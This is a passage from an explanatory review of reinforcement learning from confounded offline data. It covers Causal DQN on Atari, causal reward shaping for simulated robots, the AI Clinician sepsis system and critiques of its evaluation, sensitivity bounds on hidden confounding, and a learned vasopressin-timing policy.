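In six of the games, including Breakout and Seaquest, the mask covers only the score and the remaining lives. A confounder has to influence both the action and the result, and the score doesn't always influence the result. In Pong, for example, the built-in opponent plays the same way whatever the score. But Li and colleagues point out that these displays can reveal the level of difficulty, which would link them to the results. The demonstrator also sees colours and has a memory, while the standard learner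 sees four recent greyscale images. Confounding is still probably weaker in Breakout than in Pong, yet ordinary DQN failed just as completely in Breakout.

Poor coverage could explain the failure instead. A skilled demonstrator rarely makes bad moves, so a learner sees few examples of their consequences and may overrate those moves. The full version of the algorithm mixes some random moves into the demonstrator's play, which helps a little. Causal DQN's update would also fix this problem, because it lowers the estimate for every move that the demonstrator seldom makes. To separate the explanations, Li and colleagues could have tested ordinary DQN on the same demonstrations with the whole screen visible, and an established cautious algorithm on the masked demonstrations. They report neither test for the Atari games.

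They also do not compare Causal DQN with behavioural cloning in the main text or the appendices. When several actions have about equally good recorded results, Causal DQN picks the one the demonstrator chose most often, as a simple clone would. Some of its success may therefore come from imitation.

Results with a second demonstrator, stronger in most games, are consistent with that. Causal DQN's scores rose in seven games, but in Gopher, where the new demonstrator was weaker, its score fell from 7,327 to 4,008. Its mean score relative to the new demonstrator was only 0.55. In Boxing, the new demonstrator fought in the hidden half of the ring and Causal DQN learned nothing useful, but when Li and colleagues hid the other half instead, it reached the maximum score of 100. In Asterix, it scored 586 against the demonstrator's 250,182. Li and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator varying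 its moves in the same situation, and the formula is consistent with their explanation. If the demonstrator divides its choices among several moves, P(x | s) is low for each, and the worst case dominates every estimate.

However, Causal DQN beat the first demonstrator by 22 to 66 per cent in five games, which is more than one would expect from copying. A clone can outperform its demonstrator by always making the demonstrator's most common move in each situation, which avoids the demonstrator's occasional mistakes. Only a cloning baseline could show whether this explains margins of this size.

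The theory doesn't quite fit the games either. The confounded Markov decision process draws new hidden noise at every step, but the opponent's paddle in Pong is always close to where it was a moment ago. The proof does not cover hidden factors that persist, so L(s, x) need not be a true lower bound in Pong. The scores are still evidence that the algorithm plays well, but the guarantee does not add to that evidence.

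A later study, *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2026), uses stronger competing methods on 25 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes or solves puzzles. The expert acted on the exact positions of all objects, while the learner received small, blurry images in which some objects were partly out of sight. The standard method, flow Q-learning, already includes a term that keeps the policy close to the expert's actions, so any gain from the causal change is in addition to the benefit of imitation.

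Average success across the five groups of tasks rose from about 29 to 35 per cent, or 1.21 times the original rate. This is a far smaller gain than in the Atari games, and probably a more realistic one. In three of the groups, an existing method without any causal correction did as well or slightly better. The new algorithm also departs further from the theory, because Li and colleagues found the worst state too pessimistic as a reference point and instead used the lowest estimate from several networks trained to estimate values. Disagreement among networks trained on the same data reflects limited data and chance in training, and can be small even where hidden confounding is severe.

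### Upper bounds for a learner that can practise

Robots can often practise after studying recordings, which makes the upper bound more useful to them than the lower one. Suppose the hospital's program started from the highest possible survival rates, 0.92 for withholding the drug and 0.7725 for giving it. It would withhold the drug at first, observe a survival rate of 0.60 and lower its estimate to match. Since 0.7725 would then be the higher estimate, it would try the drug, observe 0.725 and keep giving it. The program that started from the recorded averages never tried the drug. Starting from the upper bounds leads to the right policy here, but patients die while the program is learning, so the approach suits robots and simulations better than hospitals.

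Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, put this idea into practice through reward shaping, which means giving a learner extra rewards as hints. Badly chosen hints can teach the wrong behaviour. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a safe form, in which each state has a number φ(s), its potential, and every move from s to s′ earns a bonus of

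γ · φ(s′) − φ(s)

The agent gets a bonus for moving to a more promising state and a penalty for moving to a less promising one. Over a whole run, the bonuses and penalties cancel out except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. How well the potential is chosen determines whether it speeds up learning or slows it down.

The ideal potential is the true value of each state, but estimates of it from recordings can be wrong. Li and colleagues show this with an imaginary robot that walks down a hallway. The step length it needs to keep its balance varies at random, and only the demonstrator can sense it, not the learner. For the learner, the true value is 5.0 when the robot is unstable and 5.5 when it is stable, so stability is worth something. Recordings of a demonstrator that always picks the right step give an estimate of 10 in both cases, because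 a demonstrator that can always recover has no need to be stable. Recordings of one that always picks the wrong step give −23 when unstable and −42 when stable. A potential based on this second pair of estimates would penalise the robot for regaining its balance.

They therefore use an upper bound as the potential. Its equation mirrors the one for the lower bound:

```
U(s)  =  max over x of
           P(x | s)  · [ r(s, x) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, x) · U(s′) ]
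         + P(¬x | s) · [ b + γ · max U(s′) ]
```

When the demonstrator did something else, the learner now assumes the highest reward and the best next state. Each demonstrator's recordings give a separate upper bound, and because all the bounds are valid, the learner can use the lowest. Unlike in the lower-bound method, where confounded data determine the final policy, here they only influence where the learner explores first. The learner's own trials, which are free of confounding, determine the rest.

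### A hopping robot with a missing sensor

Juliani and colleagues extended this method to simulated robots with continuous movements. One of them, Hopper, has a single leg and has to hop forward without falling. In the main experiment, the demonstrators had all eleven measurements that Hopper normally receives, while the learner lacked the angle of the thigh joint, which it needs to push off properly. The recordings covered about 3 million steps by demonstrators at three levels of skill. The learner then practised for a million steps of its own.

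With all its sensors, Hopper reaches a score of about 3,300. Without the thigh angle and without any recordings, the standard learning algorithm reached 1,450. The table also has the results over all 18 settings, which cover six simulated robots or tasks with different measurements removed, relative to that standard algorithm:

| Learner | Hopper without thigh angle (± standard deviation) | Mean, 18 settings | Median, 18 settings |
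|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no recordings | 1,450 ± 1,123 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaping from conservative value estimates | 1,096 ± 481 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shaping from an inferred reward | 1,344 ± 628 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Memory, no recordings | 2,432 ± 1,067 | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| Shaping from causal upper bound | 2,762 ± 836 | 1.29 | 1.09 |

In Hopper, the causal method scored nearly twice as high as the standard algorithm, while the two ordinary ways of using the recordings did slightly worse than ignoring them. The size of the improvement is uncertain because each method had only five runs (three for the learner with a memory) and results varied widely between runs. The causal method beat the standard algorithm in 15 of the 18 settings, usually by a small margin.

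The results do not show that the causal potential's advantage came from correcting for confounding. The causal potential is optimistic, which by itself encourages a learner to explore, while the conservative estimates are pessimistic by design and discourage exploration. A comparison with an optimistic potential that ignored confounding would have been more informative.

The learner with a memory can far outperform the causal method. When Juliani and colleagues hid the forward speed of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the standard algorithm scored 896, the causal method 1,103, and the learner with a memory 7,939. A program that remembers where the robot was a moment ago can work out how fast the robot is moving. This also means that the hidden factor carries over from one step to the next, which the model behind the bound assumes it does not. But on Walker2D and Ant, walking robots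 that are harder to control, the learner with a memory performed far worse than the standard algorithm.

The causal method worked best when the missing measurement was moderately important. With all of Hopper's joint and torso angles hidden, it scored 305 and the standard algorithm scored 304. For HalfCheetah and Ant, Juliani and colleagues multiplied the bonus by 0.001, the smallest of the four settings they tried, so the recordings can have had little influence on those results.

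The algorithm also loses some of the theory's guarantees. When actions are continuous, the probability of any exact action is zero, so the algorithm substitutes a probability density for P(x | s) and looks for the best state only among nearby states. The resulting potential may not be a true upper bound. The bonuses cancel out exactly only if they use the same discount factor as the rewards, but Juliani and colleagues used 1 for the bonuses and 0.99 for the rewards, which leaves a small permanent bonus for states with a high potential.

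### Reaching a goal past hidden dangers

In *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026) designed tasks that make the effect of confounding easier to isolate. In each task, the learner has to reach a goal by either a short route with a danger that only the demonstrator can see or a long, safe route. In the first task, a windy corridor, the short route takes about 13 steps and passes pools of lava, while the safe one takes about 39. The wind changes at random at every step. At six points on the short route, a south wind (probability 0.1) blows anyone who moves forward into the lava.

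The demonstrator feels the wind and waits when it is dangerous. The demonstrator reached the goal in all 1,000 demonstrations and took the short route in 952 of them. A learner that copies this route but can't feel the wind should survive about 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). In every run, three of the four standard methods that Huang and colleagues tested succeeded in 51.3 per cent of trials. The fourth, a form of behavioural cloning, also stayed below 60 per cent.

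This is much better evidence of confounding than the Atari results. The standard methods learned to walk to the goal well, and their failure rate was about what the hidden wind would cause. The wind is redrawn at each step, as the model requires.

The new method builds on one of the four, contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a network to distinguish states that came later in the same recording from unrelated ones. The network's score is used as a measure of how likely an action is to lead to the goal. Since every recorded walk past the lava ended well, the short route gets a high score. Huang and colleagues replace the recorded futures with simulated ones. Their simulator predicts where action x would have led on an occasion when the demonstrator chose x′. If x and x′ are the same, the prediction comes from the data. If they differ, the simulator favours the outcomes of unskilled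 play, such as falling into lava.

The method, causal contrastive reinforcement learning, succeeded in 91.9 per cent of trials and always took the safe route. The demonstrator usually did the opposite, so plain imitation cannot explain the method's choice of route.

The worst-case bound alone would not have produced this result. Only 48 of the 1,000 demonstrations took the safe route, so at the fork the lower bound for choosing it is about 0.05. The bound for the short route is about 0.5, because the demonstrator nearly always went forward there. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by building knowledge of the game into the simulator, where turning always has the same known result and a forward move can end only in a nearby cell. In their continuous tasks, they assume that similar actions have similar outcomes. These assumptions allow the method to choose correctly, but someone has to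 justify them in each new setting.

| Task | Hidden danger | Causal method | Contrastive learning | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windy corridor | Wind, redrawn at every step | 0.919 | 0.513 | below 0.60 |
| PointMaze | Swamp, redrawn at every step | 1.00 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| AntMaze | Falling rocks, set once per attempt | 0.815 | 0.629 | 0.498 |

In PointMaze, the short route crosses three patches of swamp, each of which traps the agent with probability 0.3. A learner that ignores the danger should get through with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Three of the four standard methods, including contrastive learning, had a success rate of 0.347, and the fourth reached only 0.176. All the methods had the same 6,600 episodes, including 1,451 in which the agent got stuck, so the standard methods did not fail for lack of bad examples. Most of the recorded crossings came from a demonstrator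 that could see the swamp, so the route looked safer than it is.

The AntMaze result is harder to interpret. A four-legged robot can take a direct route through two zones where rocks may fall. Each zone is randomly set as active or inactive at the start of each attempt, so the danger persists from step to step, which the model does not allow for. Huang and colleagues also collected 300 extra episodes for the causal method, in which they overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait, sent the robot forward and kept the attempts that ended in a collision. The standard methods were not trained on these episodes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement from 0.629 to 0.815 comes from the method and how much from the data.

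Those episodes help fill in the unknown term in the first equation, which is the result of an action when the demonstrator chose a different one. Overriding the demonstrator is an intervention, and here it meant walking a robot into falling rocks 300 times, which is practical only in a simulation.

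## Sepsis treatment: small hidden influences over many decisions

Programs that learn to treat patients rely on records of what doctors chose to do, because a hospital can't overrule its doctors 300 times to see how many patients are harmed, as Huang and colleagues did with their simulated robot. The best-known of these programs is the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis.

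*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system was built from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. For each admission, the researchers took up to 72 hours of data on 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and split it into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar measurements into 750 patient states. In each state, the program could choose from 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, excluding those that doctors had hardly ever given in that state. The only rewards were +100 for a patient who was alive after 90 days and −100 for one who had died. The program used the recorded moves between states to calculate the policy with the highest expected reward.

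Komorowski and colleagues then estimated the policy's value from the records of 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. The doctors' treatment scored 56.9 and the learned policy 84.5. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with the doctors' 17 per cent. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses similar to the policy's. Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre that supported the project, announced that the system matched or improved on the doctors' decisions 98 per cent of the time.

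The size of the predicted gain is a reason for doubt. On a scale from −100 to +100, a difference of 27.6 points corresponds to about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients. About 16 per 100 of these patients had died in hospital, so the policy would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths by adjusting two treatments.

### Weighting patients over many decisions

The estimate came from importance weighting, the method that misled the invented hospital. With several decisions in a row, each patient's weight is a product of one ratio per decision:

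```
weight  =  ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

ρₜ  =  probability of the recorded action under the new policy
       ÷ probability of the recorded action under the old policy
```

The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards. In the invented hospital, patients whose treatment matched the new policy had a weight of 2. After three matching decisions, a patient would have a weight of 8, but a single mismatch would reduce it to 0. To avoid giving almost every patient a weight of 0, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that their policy would follow its own recommendation only 99 per cent of the time. A single mismatch still usually left a patient with very little weight.

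As in the invented hospital, the old policy's probabilities have to come from the records, so they are wrong if the patient states leave out a confounder.

### The zero-drug policy

Doctors give vasopressors to patients with dangerously low blood pressure. These patients often die, so the records link the drugs with death. Statisticians call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment (its "indication") also predicts a worse outcome. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) write in their review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, that systems like the AI Clinician assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true". Doctors seldom record their overall impression of a patient, for example.

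In the original paper, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the doctors' policy, the learned policy, and a policy of giving no fluid or vasopressor to anyone. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this last policy scored higher than the doctors' policy in most of the 500 versions of the model. Withholding both treatments from every patient with sepsis is very unlikely to be better than ordinary care, so the result suggested that something was wrong.

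Jeter and colleagues blamed the weighting. Some patients die despite the best possible treatment, and those deaths count against the doctors. They count for almost nothing when scoring a policy that would have treated these patients differently, so a policy can score well by departing from the doctors in difficult cases. Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one step, the summary of that step can show normal pressure together with the drug, and the program may learn to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them.

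They built their own version using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments, with one-hour time steps. In one case they show, the patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the program recommended neither treatment.

Komorowski and colleagues replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They objected that a different model trained on different patients reveals little about theirs, and that one patient proves nothing. They attributed the zero-drug score to the weighting, which discards everyone who received a drug and leaves only the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias would have made the AI Clinician recommend no treatment for most patients, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

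Their explanation of the zero-drug score is convincing, but it also weakens the whole evaluation. Weighting should correct for the doctors' choices by counting the few untreated severe patients more heavily. If it failed, either the untreated patients were healthier than others in the same state (confounding) or there were too few untreated severe patients (poor coverage). The learned policy's score of 84.5 came from the same method and the same kind of states, so the same problems could affect it.

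The point about vasopressors is evidence against the simplest form of confounding by indication, but it doesn't exclude other hidden influences, such as the one in the four-hour steps. Confounding by indication would also produce the policy's preference for less fluid. The reply also reports that simulating the doctors' policy in the model gave a predicted mortality of 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data. A confounded model would pass this test too, as the weighting method did in the invented hospital.

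Randomised trials have since tested the general strategy. In one that Nguyen and colleagues review, patients given less fluid and earlier vasopressors died at about the same rate as those given more fluid. In another, restricting fluid did not reduce mortality. These trials compared fixed strategies, so they do not rule out a benefit from tailoring doses to each patient, but they make a gain of 14 lives per 100 hard to believe.

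### From the records to the bedside

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in their reply that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. They have continued to work on it. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment. In Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, which an ethics committee approved in 2022, the system ran in "shadow mode", meaning that off-duty doctors reviewed its recommendations for real patients while the doctors on duty did not see them.

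Imperial College London planned the next study, *AI Clinician XP2*, to test whether using the system at the bedside was practical, in preparation for a large randomised trial. The study was to have 64 participants in four intensive-care units. The college last updated the registration in February 2023, and a copy from 2026 lists the study's status as unknown. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no "AI clinician" had gone through a prospective randomised trial by May 2026.

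The recommendations can still cause harm when a doctor makes the final decision. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for patients described on a computer. Doctors who saw the AI Clinician's suggested dose prescribed amounts of fluid that differed by an average of 90 millilitres per hour from those prescribed by doctors who saw no suggestion. The doctors' attitude to AI made no significant difference. At a real bedside, doctors would have more information and might rely on the suggestion less.

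### How a small bias grows

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, studied how much hidden confounding such an evaluation can tolerate. They limit its strength with a number Γ (gamma). Take the doctors' odds of choosing one action over another for a patient with hidden condition u, and divide them by the same odds for a patient with the same recorded history but hidden condition u′:

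```
odds of action x over x′, given u
─────────────────────────────────   ≤  Γ
odds of action x over x′, given u′
```

If Γ is 1, the hidden factor does not influence treatment. If Γ is 2 and the doctors treat one kind of patient half the time (odds of 1 to 1), they treat another kind at most two thirds of the time (2 to 1). In the invented hospital, the odds were 9 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so Γ was 81.

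A much weaker influence can ruin an evaluation if it affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that has no effect. Suppose half the patients will survive and half will die, whatever anyone does, and the doctors have a faint sense of who will survive. At each decision, they give the drug to future survivors with probability 0.524 and to the others with probability 0.476. The first probability is only 1.1 times the second, and Γ is 1.21.

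Among patients who receive the drug every time, this ratio multiplies with each decision:

| Number of decisions | Survivors per death among the always treated | Estimated survival if always treated | Estimated survival if never treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1.1⁵ = 1.6 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.1¹⁰ = 2.6 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 1.1²⁰ = 6.7 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The true survival rate is 0.50 in every row. After twenty decisions, a useless drug seems to raise survival from 13 to 87 per cent, and more data would only reinforce this false result. The AI Clinician's patients averaged 14.4 steps, enough for the same small preference to produce a ratio of about 4.

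The example is a worst case because the hidden factor determines the outcome completely, pushes every decision in the same direction, and never changes. Only about one patient in 720,000 would receive the drug all twenty times, so in practice an evaluator would run out of patients first. For this reason, Namkoong and colleagues found estimation difficult beyond about ten steps, even before they considered confounding. But a long series of decisions worsens both the shortage of patients and the confounding, and a hospital can't dismiss hidden confounding merely because its influence on each decision is small.

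### When only one decision is confounded

The problem is smaller if the hidden factor influences only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of antibiotics on arrival at hospital. An emergency doctor told them that unrecorded conditions, such as undiagnosed heart failure, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. They assume the team then follows standard protocols that use recorded measurements. If so, only the ratio for the antibiotic decision can be wrong.

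If all rewards are positive, the simplest lower bound is the whole estimate divided by Γ. This assumes that the weighting overcounted every good outcome by the full amount, which is too pessimistic for two reasons. The patients who received the action need no correction, because their results were recorded. The hidden factor also cannot make every outcome more common than it should be, because probabilities must add up to 1. Namkoong and colleagues derive a tighter bound that accounts for both, which a neural network can learn from the records.

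For a single decision with two possible outcomes, the narrower bound takes a few lines of arithmetic. In the invented hospital, patients without the drug had a survival rate of 0.84, or odds of 5.25 to 1. Nobody knows how the treated patients would have fared without the drug, but their odds of survival must lie between 5.25 ÷ Γ and 5.25 × Γ. If Γ is 2, the lower figure is 2.625 to 1, a survival rate of 0.724. Half the patients were in each group, so withholding the drug from everyone would result in a survival rate of at least (0.84 + 0.724) ÷ 2 = 0.782. The same method gives an upper bound for treating everyone:

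| Γ | Lowest survival, drug for nobody | Highest survival, drug for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 4.4 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 81 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

As long as Γ is below about 4.4, withholding the drug is certain to be better. Above that, we can't tell from the records which choice is better. With the simple bound, the conclusion would fail at just 1.24. This kind of calculation, called a sensitivity analysis, would have warned the hospital. The staff could have asked whether the doctors' odds of giving the drug might differ by more than a factor of 4.4 between patients who look alike on paper. That is quite possible when doctors examine their patients before deciding.

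### Antibiotics and autism

Namkoong and colleagues tested the bounds in a sepsis simulator. Each simulated patient has vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, and antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation can change them over at most five steps. The researchers compared two policies that differed only in whether the patient received antibiotics at the start. The simulated doctors gave antibiotics more often to patients who were about to improve anyway, so ordinary estimates exaggerated the benefit. Immediate antibiotics really were better in the simulator, and the researchers examined how much confounding this conclusion could withstand.

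The second simulator imitates a trial with autistic children who speak very little. One plan starts with therapist-led language sessions and adds a speech-generating device after 12 weeks if progress is slow. The other uses the device from the start. The first decision is random, but at week 12 the simulated clinicians tend to give devices to children they expect to benefit, for reasons they don't record.

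| Conclusion | Γ in the simulation | Narrower bound fails at | Simple bound fails at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate antibiotics are better (true) | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.75 |
| Starting with the therapist is better (true) | 2.0 | 4.2 | not reported |
| Starting with the therapist is better (true) | 1.0 | 2.78 | 1.32 |
| Starting with the therapist is better (false) | 2.0 | 2.0 or less | 2.0 or less |

In the last row, Namkoong and colleagues set the simulator so that starting with the therapist was the worse plan. Ordinary evaluation still ranked it first, but the new bounds showed that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage. In the sepsis study, ordinary evaluation ranked the policies correctly, and the bounds added a guarantee.

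A high threshold does not by itself make a conclusion trustworthy. The hospital's false conclusion fails at 4.4, which is higher than the 4.2 for a true conclusion about autism. Confounding can raise the threshold by making the favoured policy look better than it is. The threshold is informative only when compared with a plausible Γ for the decisions in question, and people who know how those decisions were made have to estimate that Γ. The E-value in the vasopressin case requires a similar judgement.

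The assumption that only one decision is confounded also fits antibiotics better than the AI Clinician's doses. Doctors adjust fluid and vasopressors throughout a patient's stay, and at each step they may notice something that the file leaves out. Namkoong and colleagues do not extend their method to even two confounded decisions, because the calculation becomes much harder.

### Hidden factors that last

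Whether the hidden factor persists makes a great difference, according to Kausik and colleagues. They first consider factors that change at random at every step, such as an accident during treatment. If Γ is only slightly above 1, say 1 + ε, unlimited data still cannot determine a policy's value exactly. But the error of a standard method, fitted Q-evaluation, grows at most in proportion to ε times the square of the number of decisions. This is far slower than the multiplication in the example of the useless drug, where one fixed factor influenced all twenty decisions. (Kausik and colleagues compare the doctors' odds for one kind of patient with their average odds, so the invented hospital's Γ would be 9 on their scale instead of 81.)

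A factor that persists throughout a patient's treatment, such as a genetic condition, can cause much larger errors. Fitted Q-evaluation may then fail almost completely, even if the doctors ignored the factor, because the current state no longer summarises what matters about the patient. But a persistent factor also affects the whole sequence of measurements. Kausik and colleagues use this to sort patients into groups with similar courses of illness, and then evaluate the policy within each group. With enough data, this gives the correct value if the groups differ enough to tell apart.

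They tested the approach in the same sepsis simulator that Namkoong and colleagues used. It was significantly better at evaluating and improving policies than methods that ignored the hidden factor. The guarantee for persistent factors covers only those that never change. This is a problem for real patients because some hidden influences last, such as a chronic illness, while others change from hour to hour, such as a patient's appearance.

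### Caution when choosing a policy

Bounds can also help choose a policy. In confounding-robust policy improvement, a program departs from current practice only if the new policy would be better in every case that the data and the chosen Γ allow. The hospital's doctors achieved a survival rate of 0.6925, and the lower bound for withholding the drug falls below that once Γ exceeds 4.4. With Γ set to 5, the program would therefore keep the doctors' practice and avoid the 185 extra deaths. The worst-case bound behind Causal DQN, which sets no limit on Γ, favoured withholding the drug because it compared the two treatments only with each other.

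Such a program can safely improve more when its bounds are narrower. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives "sharp" bounds for a single decision, meaning that no narrower bounds would be valid given the same data and the same limit on confounding. Earlier methods searched for the worst possible weights and the best policy at the same time, which can be unstable when some weights are very large. Hess and colleagues avoid that search and extend their method to improving on an existing policy, such as standard care. Sharper bounds make fewer good policies look doubtful, but someone still has to choose Γ, the limit on confounding.

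Pace and colleagues do without Γ and instead penalise delphic uncertainty, the disagreement among models that fit the records equally well. Each model infers a hidden context from a patient's whole history and uses it to predict both the doctors' decisions and the results. To make the models differ, Pace and colleagues vary their structure and their initial assumptions about the hidden context. The learner then subtracts a penalty from the update target in Conservative Q-Learning, a version of Q-learning that already gives low scores to actions that are rare in the records:

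new target = old target − λ × (variance of the action's value across the models)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty and is as difficult to choose as Γ. Suppose the invented hospital trained two models, one in which severity plays no role and one that happens to match reality. Their estimates of survival would be 0.84 and 0.60 without the drug (variance 0.0144), and 0.545 and 0.725 with it (variance 0.0081). The penalty is larger for withholding the drug, as it should be, but the program changes its choice only if λ is above about 47. If the models had disagreed more about giving the drug than about withholding it, a larger λ would have made the mistake harder to correct.

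Pace and colleagues report that the penalty improved learned policies in a sepsis simulator and on real hospital records. The simulator result is stronger evidence because researchers can run a policy there and count the deaths. They can't do this with hospital records because nobody has treated patients according to the new policy, which is the same problem the AI Clinician's evaluators faced.

### Simulated and real patients

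With simulated patients, researchers can set the strength of the hidden factor, calculate each policy's true value and check whether a bound contains it. Namkoong and colleagues used simulation to show that ordinary evaluation ranked the two autism plans wrongly, which they could not have shown from any set of hospital records.

But the researchers also choose what kind of confounding the simulator contains. Namkoong and colleagues programmed their simulated doctors to use hidden information only once, as their method requires. The experiments show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether real doctors behave that way. The simulator is also much simpler than a hospital. It has a handful of measurements and at most five steps, while the AI Clinician used 48 variables and an average of 14 steps.

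Researchers can use hospital records to estimate roughly what Γ is realistic. They can remove a variable that doctors did record, such as whether the patient was in septic shock, and calculate how much the odds of treatment differ between patients who now look the same. Liu and colleagues found large differences of this kind in vasopressor doses within the ordinary patient states. If leaving out one known variable corresponds to a Γ of 5, a conclusion that fails at 2 deserves little trust. A conclusion that holds at 5 could still be wrong, because the doctors may have relied even more on something nobody recorded.

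## Vasopressin timing: a learned policy and a randomised trial

A randomised trial has tested a treatment choice close to one that a learned policy recommended for patients with sepsis. In septic shock, when sepsis lowers blood pressure dangerously, doctors first give the vasopressor norepinephrine. If the pressure stays low, they can raise the dose or add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels through a different mechanism. High doses of norepinephrine can disturb the heart's rhythm, which is a reason to add vasopressin early, but vasopressin can reduce the blood supply to the fingers or gut.

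Guidelines suggest adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (μg/kg/min), according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026). That range came from experience rather than from trials of timing. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes VASST, an earlier trial of 778 patients in which adding vasopressin did not improve survival overall. Among patients with milder shock, however, 26.5 per cent died within 28 days with vasopressin and 35.7 per cent without it. This hinted that starting earlier might help, although the difference in vasopressin's effect between milder and more severe cases could have been due to chance.

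### A policy that treats most patients

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to look for the best time to start vasopressin. Their study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), covers 14,453 patients who were already receiving norepinephrine at 232 American hospitals. They trained the policy on data from 3,608 patients in California, then evaluated it on 628 more from the same hospitals and 10,217 from elsewhere.

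The researchers split as much as 120 hours of each patient's treatment into one-hour steps. At each step, the program used 14 variables, including norepinephrine dose, blood lactate and an organ failure score, to decide whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose.

| In the 10,217 outside patients | Doctors | Learned policy |
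|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start, μg/kg/min (middle half of patients) | 0.37 (0.17–0.69) | 0.20 (0.08–0.45) |
| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median organ failure score (0 to 24) | 9 | 7 |

The policy and the doctors differ mainly in which patients they would treat. Doctors gave vasopressin to 3,186 of these patients and the policy recommended it for 8,884, but only 2,362 patients were in both groups. The policy would therefore have treated 6,522 patients whose doctors never gave them vasopressin. The median doses of 0.20 and 0.37 come from different sets of patients, so the gap between them does not mean that the policy would have treated the same patients that much sooner.

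### Two estimates of the benefit

Kalimouttou and colleagues first evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling, a form of off-policy evaluation. This method has the same bias as the learner if the records omit a confounder. The policy scored 31 points more than the doctors (95 per cent interval 15 to 52). Because the reward mixes survival with laboratory results, this difference can't be converted into a number of lives saved.

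The second estimate came from a regression that compared hours when doctors did what the policy recommended with hours when they did something else, after weighting for recorded differences between patients. The odds of death in hospital were lower when doctors and policy agreed (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 40 in 100 patients died when care differed from the policy, and this ratio applied to their whole stay, about 35 in 100 would die when care matched it.

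Some doctors read this as proof that timing matters. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, the critical-care specialist Natalie Achamallah concluded that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier". Hiroto and colleagues were more careful, citing OVISS in support of starting at about 0.2 μg/kg/min but calling the approach "investigational".

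The records contain little direct evidence about what happens when doctors follow the policy exactly. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the policy also recommended it, only 338 received it in the recommended hour. The favourable result held in all three outside datasets, so the policy does not merely fit the habits of a few Californian hospitals. But this does not protect against confounding, because doctors in Boston and Pittsburgh also act on information that is not recorded.

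### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value to judge how robust the odds ratio was to confounding. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced this measure in 2017. It is the minimum strength that a hidden factor's links to the treatment and the outcome would need to produce the whole association by themselves, assuming both links are equally strong.

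Suppose a hidden factor is a times as common in one group of patients as in the other, and multiplies the risk of death by b. The largest false risk ratio it can create is

a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

Replacing both a and b with E, setting the result equal to the observed risk ratio RR, and solving for E gives

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

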